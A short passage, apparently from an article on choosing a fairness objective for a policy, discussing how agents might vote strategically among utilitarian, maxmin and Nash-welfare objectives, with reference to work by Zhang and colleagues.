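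People who can predict the policy may vote for whichever objective gives them the highest reward. In the four-policy example in the first section, agent 1 would vote for the utilitarian objective and agent 2 for the maxmin one, regardless of their views on fairness. A third objective on Zhang and colleagues' list, Nash welfare, is the geometric mean of the rewards and leads to policy B, each agent's second choice. Zhang and colleagues allow for untruthful votes in their model but leave open how far the planner could encourage honest ones.
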